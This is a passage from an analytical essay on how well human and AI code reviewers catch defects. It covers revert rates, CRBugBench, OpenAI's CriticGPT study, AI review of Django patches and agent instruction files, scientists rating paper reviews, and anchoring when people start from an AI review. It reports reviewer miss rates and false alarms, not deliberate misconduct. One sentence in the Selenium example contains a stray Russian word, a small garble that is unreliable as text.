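The revert rate might also stay flat simply because the increase in faults is too small to notice among changes in the rate that have other causes. In the earlier illustration, 20% of changes are faulty and a human reviewer catches 60% of the faulty changes they review. If authors fix whatever a reviewer catches and AI reviewers catch nothing, 9.3 faulty changes in every 100 reach the code base when humans review 89% of changes, and 11.8 do when they review 68%. This increase of about a quarter matters to customers, even if it may not be visible in the revert rate. Since the company also merged roughly three times as many changes, the total number of faulty changes reaching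 the code base would have more than tripled.

The revert rate makes it unlikely that AI-written changes were often so broken that developers had to withdraw them at once. He and colleagues similarly see evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but say they cannot rule out problems that don't lead to reverts or quick fixes.

### More code, longer reviews and no more features

Reviewers at a much larger group of companies face the same pressure. Harvard economists Fiona Chen and James Stratton used records from 2021 to March 2026 from more than 700 software companies with over 700,000 employees. After companies adopted AI agents, the number of lines of code rose by 30% and the number of pull requests by 23%, according to UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases*. The rate at which companies completed tasks and major features in their planning systems did not change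 significantly.

The average time from opening a pull request to merging it rose by 49%, and comments per pull request rose by 35%. The share of pull requests on which reviewers requested changes nearly doubled. Infobae's *Aumenta el reemplazo de programadores y desarrolladores de software* (2026) gives the same figures and adds that they come from comparing each company before and after it adopted the tools. The share of employees who review code also rose by 14%.

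A pull request that takes longer to merge may not have been read more carefully, because it can spend most of that time waiting for review. LinearB, which sells tools for managing software development, examined 2.7 million pull requests from 253 organisations. Those written by AI agents waited over five times as long for review as the others, according to ETN's *Tekoäly kirjoittaa koodia nopeammin kuin ihminen ehtii tarkastaa*.

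Demands for changes could have nearly doubled because submissions got worse or because reviewers got stricter, and these explanations have opposite implications for the risk that an approved change is faulty. In the earlier illustration, with 20% of changes faulty, a 40% miss rate and a 10% false alarm rate, the reviewer rejects 20% of all changes. Suppose that share doubles to 40%. If the reviewer hasn't changed, 60% of submissions must now be faulty, and the risk in an approved change has risen from 10% to 40%. If the submissions haven't changed, a stricter reviewer might, for example, be catching 80% of the faulty changes and objecting to 30% of the sound ones, which would lower the risk to about 7%.

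Reviewers also ask for changes over style, so both explanations could be wrong. A count of rejections isn't enough to tell which, if either, is right. Someone would have to check a sample of the approved changes.

The flat feature counts also don't prove that review is holding companies back. A preliminary version of the study, covering 500 companies, likewise found no significant increase in features. Jellyfish, the analytics company that supplied the data, suggested in discussing that version that the limit might be deciding what to build, design, testing or coordination between teams, and that companies might be using AI mainly for low-risk chores. It added that code quality did not seem to be suffering and that its own data showed pull requests moving faster, the opposite of the later 49% figure. The later figure concerns agents that submit whole changes, which may explain the difference.

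*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) finds a similar gap between how much code people write and how much software they release, and attributes it to human bottlenecks. It also finds moderately more new apps in four app marketplaces, but no increase in total use. Like Chen and Stratton's figures, these findings measure output, so they don't show whether the released software has more or fewer defects.

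### How often people review AI-written code in open source

In their data from open-source projects on GitHub, Agarwal and colleagues found that more than half of the merged pull requests by AI agents in mid-2025 had received no human review. By early 2026, that share had fallen close to the 14% or so that is normal for human-written pull requests. Over the same period, He and colleagues saw human review of agents' work become rarer in their company. Agarwal and colleagues also cite a study by Yu and colleagues in which individual reviewers approved more and commented less over time.

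One difficulty is deciding who counts as an independent reviewer. For 40.1% of the agents' pull requests, the only person who examined the change was the developer who had set the agent to work. Among human-written pull requests, 21.5% were examined, but not by an independent reviewer. AI-written changes get more independent review than human-written ones if the developer who set the agent to work counts as an independent reviewer, and less if that developer counts as the author. Both choices are defensible, because the developer didn't write the code and may read it with fresh eyes, but also chose the task, wrote the instructions and wants the job finished.

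*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined over 2,000 repositories from 224 organisations working on AI. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI use. The rate was typically lower for pull requests with such traces, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points, but the gap disappeared after weighting the results by contributor. A few prolific contributors whose work is rarely reviewed could produce that pattern.

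*On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most pull requests written jointly by people and AI closed without explicit review. Contributors with little ownership of the code got their AI-assisted changes approved faster, and with less scrutiny, than core members did. One would hope for the reverse, since outsiders know the program less well. Some maintainers may have read a change and merged it without recording a review, so more changes may have been reviewed than the records show.

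### What developers say about their own reviews

Logs can't show whether a reviewer understood the code, so researchers survey engineers. LeadDev, a publication for engineering leaders, surveyed 377 engineers and managers in the United States and Europe, 325 of whom answered every question. CodeRabbit, which sponsored the survey, sells AI code review and benefits if people believe human reviewers can't cope. Kerner (2026), in *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders say the AI agents*, reports that 82% of respondents said developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it.

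Their other answers suggest that manual review can involve little scrutiny. Fifty-eight percent said they understand the intent of the code but not every detail, and 11% said they mostly check that it runs and passes the tests. Only 26% were very confident that they understand AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. In the late-fee example from the beginning, a reviewer who understands only the intent would see that the change stops fees on bills paid on the due date, but might miss what happens when that date is a public holiday.

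Help Net Security's *Senior engineers are spending their week cleaning up AI-generated code* reports on a survey by New Relic, which sells software for monitoring running programs. Leaders at US technology companies rated AI-generated code above their own engineers' code at the time of review. Yet most teams said they often ship AI-generated code without checking it line by line, and the study attributes close to twice as many critical problems in production to it as to "peer-reviewed human-authored code."

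If the AI-generated code in that last comparison often went unread and the human-written code was reviewed, the difference could come from who wrote the code or from the missing review. Help Net Security gives no sample size, and New Relic has an interest in the finding that faults appear only in running software. The survey gives reason to test whether reviewers overrate AI-written code because it looks tidy, but it can't show whether they do.

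Agarwal and colleagues instead analysed what practitioners write in public. The 3,100 "opinions" in their title are 1,263 web articles and 1,837 Reddit threads, sampled from a larger collection. A language model labelled the claims in each document and found usable material in 2,669 of them. From these labels, the researchers built by hand a theory that links 26 factors, such as review load, reviewers' skill and code quality, through 67 relationships.

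Their main conclusion is that whether AI agents make software better or worse depends on how a team organises review and on its members' expertise. They present this as a theory for others to test. Vocal early adopters and vendors write more than their share of such documents, and an AI system may have written some of them. The collection is therefore evidence of which explanations practitioners believe, but not of how many developers approve code they haven't read.

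### Defects that nobody found

None of these records includes the defects that nobody has noticed. The Cisco tool logged the defects that reviewers reported, and a revert marks a defect that somebody later noticed. Even noticed defects often go uncounted, since only 22% of LeadDev's respondents said that their organisations track escaped defects.

Suppose reviewers at each of two companies find 12 defects, and users later report 3 more. Both companies will calculate, as Fagan did, that review caught 12 of 15 defects, or 80%. If 5 defects remain undiscovered at the first company and 50 at the second, the true rates are 60% and 18%. The records don't show this difference, and more years of records would help only as users ran into the remaining defects.

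Seeded defects and random audits come closer to measuring how many defects escape review, but they take time that a busy team would rather spend on waiting pull requests. Still, at the company that He and colleagues studied, a careful audit of 300 randomly chosen approvals without comments would reveal more about escaped defects than the revert history of all 196,212 pull requests.

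## AI reviewers and human reviewers compared

Most recent studies of AI reviewers either test them alone or treat the defects that people found as the full list. A direct comparison would give AI and human reviewers the same faulty code and count the defects each finds, then give both some sound code and count the false alarms. The main study that did this tested models that are now more than two years old.

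### CriticGPT, 2024

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI compared human reviewers with ChatGPT and with CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 they had trained to write criticisms of code. The human reviewers were contractors from the pool whose ratings OpenAI used to train ChatGPT. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python, spent a median of about 50 minutes on each item, and could run the code and consult manuals.

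The code was two sets of short Python answers written by ChatGPT. In the first set, contractors planted subtle bugs and described each one as if they had caught it in review. OpenAI asked them to check that an AI critic missed the bug at least once in three attempts, which made these bugs harder for AI systems to find. The second set contained ChatGPT's own mistakes, but only those that a human rater had already noticed, which made them easier for people to find.

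One naturally occurring mistake was in a function that ChatGPT wrote to open files only inside a folder called "/safedir". The code checked whether a file's path began with those characters, so files in a folder called "/safedir2" would also have passed. CriticGPT pointed out that users could get around the check by giving a folder a similar name.

Both models caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than the contractors did. The paper's main text charts the three detection rates without printing the percentages. Contractors who didn't know who had written each criticism preferred the models' criticisms to the human ones more than 80% of the time for inserted bugs and 63% of the time for natural ones. The 63% figure isn't a detection rate, because the contractors also judged whether a criticism was concise, accurate and free of trivial complaints.

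McAleese and colleagues attribute the contractors' poor results mainly to their writing fewer comments than the models. They add that the contractors sometimes didn't know the Python library involved and that some of the bugs were very hard to spot. The lower number of comments may have as much to do with effort as with ability. The researchers also say that some people could surely outperform the models, and that they tested a representative sample of their experienced contractors, not the best reviewers available. An engineer who has maintained a program for years might do much better on that program than a contractor does on an unfamiliar snippet.

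The models also reported imaginary bugs and trivial faults much more often than people did. Contractors working with CriticGPT invented fewer bugs than CriticGPT did alone. Models that invented more bugs also tended to catch more real ones, because a longer list of complaints is more likely to include any given fault. Nearly all of this code contained a known bug, so the comparison doesn't show how often models or people would reject sound code.

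In a further test, CriticGPT reviewed ChatGPT training answers, mostly not about code, that a contractor had rated "flawless". When it reported a problem, a person reread the answer alongside the criticism, and in 24% of those cases the person agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second contractor rated "flawless" answers without any criticism, only 6% got a similarly poor rating. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had already flagged, and a persuasive criticism may have swayed the person reading it. Still, the first contractors had evidently passed a fair number of bad answers.

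A search found no successor study from 2025 or 2026 in which people and newer AI systems reviewed the same seeded defects. One may exist, but the recent evidence below comes from studies with other designs.

### Bugs that people caught and bugs that got past them

In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) asked whether AI could both write and review software with almost no human supervision. Most of them work at Microsoft, which owns GitHub and its Copilot tools. Their benchmark, CRBugBench, contains 1,000 pull requests from 98 open-source projects, each with one bug that people later confirmed and fixed. In 500, a human reviewer pointed out the bug and the author fixed it before merging. In the other 500, someone reported the bug after the merge, and the researchers traced it to the pull request that introduced it.

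The AI reviewers saw the pull request, its description and the rest of the code base. They didn't know that there was a bug to find. Each wrote a list of findings, with the most serious first, and a panel of three AI models decided whether the known bug was among the top five. The best reviewer, Claude Opus 5 running in GitHub's Copilot tool, produced these results, converted here from percentages to counts:

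| | AI found the bug | AI missed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People caught it before merging | 398 | 102 | 500 |
| People noticed it only after merging | 321 | 179 | 500 |
| Total | 719 | 281 | 1,000 |

The AI reviewer found 71.9% of the bugs. Yang and colleagues compare this with a human figure of 50% and say that people and AI together would catch 82.1%. The human figure is 50% because the researchers chose to include 500 bugs that people had caught and 500 that they had missed, so it isn't a measured detection rate. With 700 caught and 300 missed, the human figure would have been 70% and the AI reviewer's about 75%. The 82.1% depends on the same choice, since it combines the 500 bugs that people caught with the 321 others that the AI reviewer found. The researchers say that they came across similar numbers of the two kinds while building the benchmark, but they searched for and filtered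 each kind differently.

The benchmark can't show that AI reviewers find more defects than people, because no group of human reviewers looked for the same 1,000 bugs under the same conditions. People reviewed many of these pull requests in their ordinary work, but some of the changes whose bugs escaped may have had little or no review.

The two rows are more useful read separately. The AI reviewer found 80% of the bugs that people had caught and 64% of those they had missed. In the earlier illustration, a second human reviewer caught only 30% of what the first had missed, so 64% would be very good for a second check. That figure probably overstates what an AI reviewer would add at work.

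The benchmark includes only bugs that somebody eventually noticed, and the bugs that nobody has noticed may be harder for AI systems too. The models may also have seen some of the later fixes in training, because the projects are public and the tasks go back to 2015. On 800 further tasks from two private repositories at a large company, which the models can't have seen in training, performance fell by up to 25.5%. Having seen the fixes may not explain the whole drop, since only 23% of the bugs in the private code were visible in the diff alone, compared with 46% in the public code. Yang and colleagues estimate that this difference accounts for a fifth of the performance gap.

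The benchmark also doesn't measure the false alarm rate. Claude Opus 5 reported about six findings per pull request, and the researchers checked only whether one of them matched the known bug. The others could be real defects, trivial points or mistakes. A team that blocked every change this reviewer commented on might well block nearly all of its sound changes too.

The upward trend is more trustworthy than the exact percentages, because every model was tested on the same tasks. Claude Opus 4.6, the best of the February 2026 models, found 47.7% of the bugs, and Claude Opus 5 found 71.9% in July. A figure for AI reviewers can be badly out of date within six months, whereas the 1970s and 1980s experiments on human reviewers are still informative.

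### The newest models, with nobody to compare them with

*How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) tested more recent models and measured both kinds of error. Three Claude 5.5 models reviewed 90 patches that AI agents had written for Django, a widely used web framework. All 90 had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified. A stricter set of tests and a later check of the labels divided them into 55 faulty patches and 35 sound ones.

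Each model reviewed every patch three times, at low, medium and high "effort", a setting that controls how much work a model does before it answers. The reviewers could read and run the code but had no internet access. The instructions allowed them to reject a patch only if it failed to meet a requirement or had a functional defect that mattered. The table shows how many faulty patches each reviewer accepted and how many sound ones it rejected.

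| Model | Effort | Faulty patches accepted, of 55 | Sound patches rejected, of 35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | Low | 37 (67%) | 2 (6%) |
| Opus 5.5 | Medium | 26 (47%) | 2 (6%) |
| Opus 5.5 | High | 25 (45%) | 2 (6%) |
| Sonnet 5.5 | Low | 36 (65%) | 2 (6%) |
| Sonnet 5.5 | Medium | 33 (60%) | 3 (9%) |
| Sonnet 5.5 | High | 27 (49%) | 3 (9%) |
| Haiku 5.5 | Low | 43 (78%) | 2 (6%) |
| Haiku 5.5 | Medium | 35 (64%) | 7 (20%) |
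| Haiku 5.5 | High | 28 (51%) | 4 (11%) |

Even the best reviewer accepted 45% of the faulty patches. Shen and colleagues estimate that about 17% of the AI-written Django patches that pass the ordinary tests are faulty. At that rate, approval by Opus 5.5 at high effort would lower the chance that a patch is faulty from about 17% to about 9%. They conclude that no setting makes the reviewer a strong safeguard against faulty patches.

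The 45% miss rate can't be compared directly with the 50% or so in experiments with people, because nobody gave these patches to human reviewers. Every faulty patch had already passed one set of tests, which removes the faults that are easiest to notice. We can't tell from the study whether experienced Django developers would have missed 20% of the remaining faults or 80%.

The labels are also open to dispute. After collecting the data, the researchers rechecked all 90 labels against written rules and changed eleven. They relabelled eight patches from faulty to sound, mostly because the failing test required something the original request did not specify, such as the exact wording of a message. They relabelled three from sound to faulty because the patches mishandled an input that no test covered. Language models applied the rules, each of the three researchers checked 30 patches, and the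 first author made the final decisions. Correcting labels after seeing the results risks favouring the reviewer, though the main conclusions were the same under the original labels.

A larger doubt is whether all 55 patches were really faulty. Claude Opus 5.5, one of the models under test, also judged whether the original request required what each failing test checked. It judged that the request clearly required this for only 6 patches, did not for 32, and was unclear for 14. (No test had caught the other three.) If the 32 patches are acceptable, a reviewer was right to accept them. Without them, Opus 5.5 at high effort accepted 8 of the remaining 23, or 35%. Its true miss rate on these patches could therefore be well below 45%, but no person has checked its judgments, so the size of the difference is unknown.

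At high effort, Opus 5.5 rejected 22 of the 55 faulty patches for the defect that made them faulty. It accepted another 14 even though its comments described that defect. It may have treated the missing behaviour as something the request didn't require. A team that reads only the verdicts would miss those 14 defects.

Shen develops Trust My Bot, a product that has an AI reviewer check every change, and Zhang belongs to the same organisation. They have a commercial reason to want such gates to look effective, but they reported that the one they tested was weak. They publicly filed their hypotheses for Opus 5.5 before its main reviews began, but did not do this for the two smaller models. An AI agent running on Opus 5.5 wrote the analysis code and drafted the paper, which the authors say they reviewed.

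The Django reviewers wrongly approved far more patches than they wrongly rejected. By contrast, *RTLReviewBench* (2026) tested twelve AI reviewers on hardware code, which describes the circuits on a chip, and found that their main failing was rejecting correct designs. The reviewers were given pairs of designs, one correct and one with a bug, and the bugs were mostly real errors made by language models. On a set of difficult pairs, the best reviewer judged both designs correctly only 77% of the time. The two studies differ in models, instructions and type of code, so it's hard to say why the reviewers erred in opposite directions. Neither study provides enough evidence to claim that AI reviewers are generally too lenient or too strict.

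*RTLReviewBench* also found that reviewers missed real bugs more often than artificial ones made by altering correct code. If this is also true of the bugs OpenAI's contractors planted, CriticGPT's detection rate on them was probably higher than it would have been on real mistakes. The same could apply to human reviewers in experiments with seeded defects.

### When human comments are the answer key

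Another group of studies reports much lower figures for AI reviewers. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) examined 2,870 pull requests that change agent instruction files. These plain-language files, such as AGENTS.md, tell an AI coding agent which commands to run and which conventions to follow in a project. No automated test can check whether such an instruction is true or necessary, so review is the main safeguard. Over 70% of the pull requests got no review that raised a real point about the instructions.

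The researchers collected the concerns that human reviewers had raised in the remaining pull requests and removed the few that proved wrong. They then ran three AI reviewers on the same changes, with access to the full repository. Of the 1,912 human concerns, OpenCode with a DeepSeek model recovered 3.9%, Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 recovered 3.2%, and Codex with GPT-5.5 recovered 1.3%. Together, the three recovered 6.9%. Two human judges scored the results and counted a match only if they could quote a passage in which the AI reviewer raised the same concern.

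Many of these concerns are not defects in the sense used here. The largest category, with 648 entries, was completeness, where a reviewer wanted a rule or an example that the file lacked. Other reviewers thought an instruction was too obvious to include. An AI reviewer could write a sensible review without raising any of these points. But differences in taste don't fully explain the low score. In the correctness categories, such as wrong facts, broken commands and outdated advice, the best of the three AI reviewers recovered only 27 of 551 entries, or about 5%. None of the three raised any of the 38 concerns about instructions that referred to nonexistent files or commands.

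Codex did worst partly because about a third of its reviews were under 600 characters and dismissed the change in a sentence without discussing the instructions. In CRBugBench, the same underlying model, GPT-5.5, had a different tool and a higher effort setting, and it found 63% of the bugs that people had caught before merging. CRBugBench also filtered human comments more strictly. It started with 8,639 comment threads and kept 865 that identified a real bug, whereas the instruction-file benchmark kept almost every comment that made a point. The result for instruction files is therefore weak evidence of how well AI systems review code, as Yang, He and Zhou acknowledge. They cite benchmarks of ordinary code review in which single tools score between 20% and 77%.

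All such scores are biased. Suppose a change contains ten defects. Human reviewers find five of them, and an AI reviewer finds six, only two of which the human reviewers also found.

| | Human reviewers | AI reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Defects found, of ten | 5 | 6 |
| True detection rate | 50% | 60% |
| Score when the human findings are the standard | 100% | 40% |
| Score when the AI findings are the standard | 33% | 100% |

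If the human reviewer's findings are the standard, the human scores 100% and the AI reviewer scores 40%, even though the AI reviewer did better. The AI reviewer's other four findings get no credit. If the study also counts them as false alarms, the AI reviewer's precision appears to be 33%, although all six of its findings were real. The error grows as the overlap between the two reviewers' findings shrinks. Using an AI reviewer's findings as the standard would bias the comparison just as strongly in favour of AI.

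The instruction-file study cannot count valid concerns that only the AI reviewers raised, though there were probably some. In the projects' own records, the researchers judged that 57% of the AI reviewers' 2,042 relevant comments raised a genuine point, compared with 74% of the human comments. Among 139 pull requests in which both people and AI had reviewed a file written by an AI system, people raised a concern that the AI had missed in 109. Comparing the two would also require the number in which the AI raised a valid concern that the people had missed.

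One of the study's examples shows how the standard can go wrong. Two AI reviewers objected to a file that called Java 21 the latest version with long-term support, insisting that the latest was Java 25. The study calls this a fabrication because a human reviewer had confirmed that Java 21 was right. But Java 25 was released with long-term support in September 2025, before the researchers ran these AI reviewers. The models may have been right that Java 25 was the latest such version, and wrong only about when it became the latest.

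### Scientists judge both kinds of review

Experts can avoid this bias by judging each finding on its merits, whoever made it. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) did this for reviews of scientific papers. They selected 82 papers with public referee reports from *Nature* and related journals, and had three AI systems review the manuscripts as first submitted. Then 45 scientists spent 469 hours judging whether each of 2,960 criticisms was correct, important and supported by enough evidence.

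For each paper, a scientist also chose the best and worst human reviewer. The table gives averages across papers. A criticism counts in the last column only if it passed all three tests.

| Reviewer | Criticisms that were correct | Criticisms that passed all three tests |
|---|---|---|
| Best human reviewer | 92% | 48% |
| Worst human reviewer | 79% | 36% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 84% | 53% |
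| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 82% | 50% |

AI reviewers made more false criticisms than the best human reviewer, but their correct criticisms were more often important. GPT-5.2 did better than the best human reviewer on the combined measure, and the other two models were not clearly different from that reviewer. The comparison is demanding because most papers had about three human reviewers and the scientist picked the best. All three models are now about a year old.

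However, each AI reviewer could make at most five criticisms, while human reviewers could write as many as they liked and averaged almost nine. Kim and colleagues describe the limit as a stricter bar for the AI reviewers. It could just as well have helped them, since a reviewer limited to five points will leave out the typing errors and minor suggestions that lower a human reviewer's average. In total, the best human reviewers made about twice as many criticisms that passed all three tests as GPT-5.2 did (544 against 259), so an author who wants to fix as many problems as possible might prefer the longer human review. The researchers also told the AI reviewers to support every point with quotations, which probably helped them on evidence.

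The ratings are uncertain. Two scientists rating the same criticism agreed 86% of the time on whether it was correct, but only 60% of the time on how much it mattered. Nobody knows how many flaws the papers contained, so the reviewers' scores measure the quality of the criticisms they reported, which is closer to precision than to the share of flaws they found. A reviewer who found one serious flaw out of twenty and reported nothing else would score 100%.

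### What only one side finds

The scientists' study is also the best source on overlap, because they didn't assume that either the AI or the human reviewers were right. About 26% of the AI reviewers' criticisms matched nothing a human reviewer had written. The scientists rated 82% of these correct, about the same share as for the AI criticisms that people had also made, though somewhat fewer were highly significant. The three AI reviewers together raised only 46% of the human reviewers' points. They raised 59% of the human points that passed all three tests, so an author who relied on AI alone would have missed about two in five of the best human criticisms.

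One AI reviewer covered 27% of a human reviewer's points, and another human covered 26%. By this measure, an AI reviewer differs from a given person about as much as a second person does. The AI reviewers seem to have differed less from one another. If each criticism from one reviewer is paired with each criticism from another, 21% of the pairs from two AI reviewers make the same point, against about 3% of the pairs from two people. Much of that gap could come from the length of the lists. Two reviewers who agree on two points out of four have two matches among 16 pairs, or 12.5%, while two who agree on two points out of nine have two among 81, or about 2.5%. The human lists were about twice as long on average, which makes about four times as many pairs. If the number of matches stayed the same, that would explain about a fourfold difference, but not the whole sevenfold difference.

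The studies of code also suggest that AI reviewers tend to miss the same faults. Opus 5.5 at medium effort accepted 26 of the 55 faulty Django patches. Haiku 5.5 at high effort accepted 21 of those 26 (81%), compared with 51% of all 55. Both models come from one company, and the 81% may be too high, because some of the disputed patches may be sound, in which case both models were right to accept them.

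Yang and colleagues tried combining reviews by models from different companies. GPT-5.6 Sol alone found 49% of the bugs that human reviewers had missed. Combining three of its reviews raised this to 54%, and combining reviews from three different models, two from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, gave 53%. Three reviewers who each found half of the bugs independently would together find about 88%. Only the top five findings of the combined review counted, so it may have lost a few bugs that one of the individual reviews had found, but mixing models had no visible advantage over combining reviews from one model.

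An AI reviewer may therefore add more to a human review than to another AI review. In CRBugBench, the AI reviewer missed 20% of the bugs that people had caught and 36% of those they hadn't, so AI and human misses are correlated but far from identical. With the base rate of 20% used earlier, a change approved by a person who misses half of the faulty changes has a 12% risk of being faulty. If an AI reviewer then catches 64% of the remaining faulty changes and rejects 10% of the sound ones, the risk falls to about 5%. The 10% is an assumption, because the benchmark didn't measure false alarms, and the 64% applies only to known bugs in public projects.

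The kinds of defect that each side finds are harder to establish. Yang and colleagues found people relatively better at catching problems that make code hard to maintain, with 2.7 times the odds, and relatively worse at catching severe bugs and reliability problems. But they counted a bug as caught if a reviewer found it before the merge, and as missed if it surfaced later. A severe bug that escapes review will probably crash something and be reported, while awkward code seldom leads to a bug report and so is seldom counted as missed. This alone could make people look good at finding maintenance problems and bad at finding severe bugs.

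AI reviewers were clearly weaker on bugs that require knowledge from outside the diff. In the benchmark's statistical model, the odds of finding a bug were 2.6 times as high when it was visible in the diff. Most failures happened after the reviewer had opened the right file. Across the six large models tested, 96% of reviews inspected the file containing the bug, but only 56% identified it. The researchers also describe a change to Selenium, a tool for testing websites, that contained a faulty condition. The comment beside the условие condition and the author's description both stated what it was supposed to do, but every model endorsed the faulty code.

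AI and human reviewers of instruction files differ mainly in what they comment on. Formatting and structure accounted for 19% of AI comments and 3% of human comments, while missing content accounted for 5% of AI comments and 25% of human comments. Almost all the reviewers who asked whether a rule should exist, or noticed that it was out of date, were human. Such judgments often require knowing the project's history and what its maintainers want. In the scientists' study, the most common causes of the AI reviewers' false criticisms were misunderstanding a subfield's usual methods, losing track of material spread across long papers and their supplements, and exaggerating minor problems.

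## What happens when people review with AI help

The earlier estimate that an AI reviewer could cut the risk in an approved change from 12% to about 5% is for an AI that separately checks a change after a person has approved it. But the AI's comments may already be on the screen when the engineer starts reading. The comments could point out defects that the engineer would have overlooked. They could also lead the engineer to check the AI's points and look less carefully at everything else, which is a form of anchoring, where people rely too much on what they saw first.

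Let a be the share of defects on the AI's list, k the share of those that the person keeps, and r the share of the remaining defects that the person finds unaided. The two together then detect

a·k + (1 − a)·r.

Suppose an engineer working alone finds half of all defects, and the AI's list contains 40% of them. If the engineer keeps all of those and still finds half of the rest, the pair finds 70%. If the list makes the engineer so inattentive that they find only 10% of the rest, the pair finds 46%, which is less than the engineer would have found alone.

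### Developers who start from an AI review

*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) reports a controlled experiment with 29 developers, who had a median of ten years' programming experience. The researchers recorded more than 50 hours of reviewing. The experiment used six small programs, including a tic-tac-toe game and a to-do list. Each program had a Java and a Python version, which ranged from 75 to 528 lines, and the researchers planted 48 problems across the twelve versions.

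Developers reviewed up to three programs, each under a different condition. In one, they worked alone. In another, they started from a review that GPT-4 had written through ChatGPT Plus, and could keep, change or delete its comments and add their own. In the third, they started from a review that listed every planted problem. The researchers had written this review and had ChatGPT rephrase it, but told the developers it was generated automatically. They wanted to see how people would use a perfect tool. The analysis covers 72 reviews, 24 for each condition.

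| | No AI review | GPT-4 review first | Complete review first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted problems found | 50% (median) | 50% (median) | Usually 100% |
| Problems reported, on average | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Average time | 42 minutes | 56 minutes | 57 minutes |
| Average confidence, from 1 to 5 | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

Developers given a GPT-4 review kept an average of 89% of its points, so they reported about 50% more problems than those who worked alone, but they found no more of the planted problems. Two outside developers rated the seriousness of the problems from 1 to 3. The planted problems averaged 2.2, the others that people found alone averaged 1.8, and the others that GPT-4 suggested averaged 1.6. Tufano and colleagues conclude that the AI review increased the number of minor problems developers reported, but not the number of serious ones.

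By the researchers' own classification, only about 14 of these 48 "serious" problems affected what the program did, so most were not defects in the sense used here. The rest were problems such as duplicated code, overlong functions and documentation that didn't match the code. GPT-4 missed one of the defects, in a number converter that used base 8 for hexadecimal instead of base 16.

The experiment was also too small to rule out a large effect. In the statistical model, the GPT-4 review made almost no difference to the odds of finding a planted problem, but the margin of error extends from about half the odds to about double. Someone who finds 50% of the problems alone could therefore find anywhere from a third to two thirds of them with help.

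The AI reviews didn't save time either. Developers who had them took longer on average, though the differences in the table could be due to chance, and the researchers had to discard 13 of the 72 timings. Even developers with the complete list had to read each comment and check it against the code.

GPT-4 came out in 2023, and current models find far more defects, so the experiment is a poor guide to how much an AI review can contribute today. It may be more informative about how people respond to an AI review.

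### Did the AI review narrow the search?

GPT-4's reviews contained an average of 42% of the planted problems, and the developers who started from them ended up with a median of 50%. If the developers kept everything GPT-4 got right, they found only about 14% of what it missed (8 of the remaining 58 percentage points), though this figure is rough because it compares an average with a median. Tufano and colleagues attribute this to anchoring, since people who could find half of the problems alone added very few to GPT-4's list.

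Overlap between the problems GPT-4 and the developers found could also explain the shortfall. If GPT-4 found only problems that the developers would have found anyway, the combined result would be 50% even if the developers searched as carefully as ever. If the two found problems independently, it would be 71%. We can't tell from the published averages how much of the shortfall came from overlap and how much from inattention.

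The researchers also counted the lines of code that reviewers commented on. The 24 unaided reviews covered 484 different lines and the 24 that started from GPT-4's review covered 371, although individual reviews in both groups covered about the same number. Reviewers who started from the same list commented on more of the same places. Part of this overlap comes from the GPT-4 comments they kept, so it doesn't prove that they ignored the rest of the program. But when a team requires two approvals and both engineers start from the same AI review, they are more likely to miss the same defects, which makes the second approval worth less.

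Directing a reviewer's attention can also help. Tufano and colleagues describe an experiment by Spadini and colleagues in which 85 participants reviewed code with or without earlier comments on it. The comments helped people find particular types of bug they would otherwise have overlooked. In another experiment, with 106 participants, Fregnan and colleagues found that people were more likely to notice bugs in the files they inspected first. These results fit the finding that simply telling reviewers to look for security flaws made them much more likely to find one. An AI comment about one missing input check might prompt an engineer to look for others, so whether AI comments widen or narrow a reviewer's search may depend on what they mention.

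AI reviewers raise points that people don't. *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) compared ChatGPT's comments with those of human reviewers on 179 pull requests. ChatGPT repeated only 10% of the improvements that people had suggested, but it raised many others, and about 40% of those were meaningful. An engineer who started from these reviews would see many useful new points, but even more that were not worth raising.

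### Contractors working with CriticGPT

McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI also tested human-machine teams by filling in the review form with comments from CriticGPT before a contractor reviewed the code. Contractors often kept a comment unchanged or deleted it. They edited comments less often and seldom added new ones.

The teams' reviews were much less likely to omit a serious problem than those of contractors working alone, but no less likely than CriticGPT's own reviews. The teams invented fewer problems than CriticGPT but more than contractors working alone. The contractors on the teams contributed mainly by deleting false claims, and little through the formula's r, the defects they found themselves.

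Teams of contractors working with CriticGPT made fewer false or trivial complaints than CriticGPT alone for the same coverage of real problems, whether the researchers set it to write long or short reviews. Other contractors preferred the teams' reviews to unaided human ones 60% of the time, compared with 63% for CriticGPT alone, so the human editing didn't visibly improve overall ratings.

In a less well-known experiment from the same paper, contractors had 20 minutes to pick the correct one of two solutions to a difficult programming contest problem, without running the code. Giving them an AI critique of each solution didn't help significantly. McAleese and colleagues had needed many attempts to generate wrong solutions that could fool people, and they suspect that a single critique was too little effort to expose the fault. They also used an early version of the critic. Still, AI help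 can't be expected to do much when the AI reviewer can't see what is wrong either.

Both experiments suggest that how much an engineer and an AI find together depends mostly on the AI's detection rate. In CRBugBench, the benchmark from Yang and colleagues, the best AI reviewer found 72% of known bugs. If an AI's list contains 70% of the defects and an anchored engineer finds only 14% of the rest, together they find 74%. That is much better than the 50% or so an engineer might find alone, but only 4 points better than the AI alone. Tufano's result that AI help does not increase the number of serious problems reviewers find is therefore probably out of date, but people may still add little to the AI's list.

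This extrapolates from experiments with old models. Yang and colleagues (2026) still cite Tufano's experiment when they warn against trusting AI reviews too much. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) calls for controlled and field studies of automation bias, fatigue and calibration in people who review AI-written pull requests.

### Law students checking court cases

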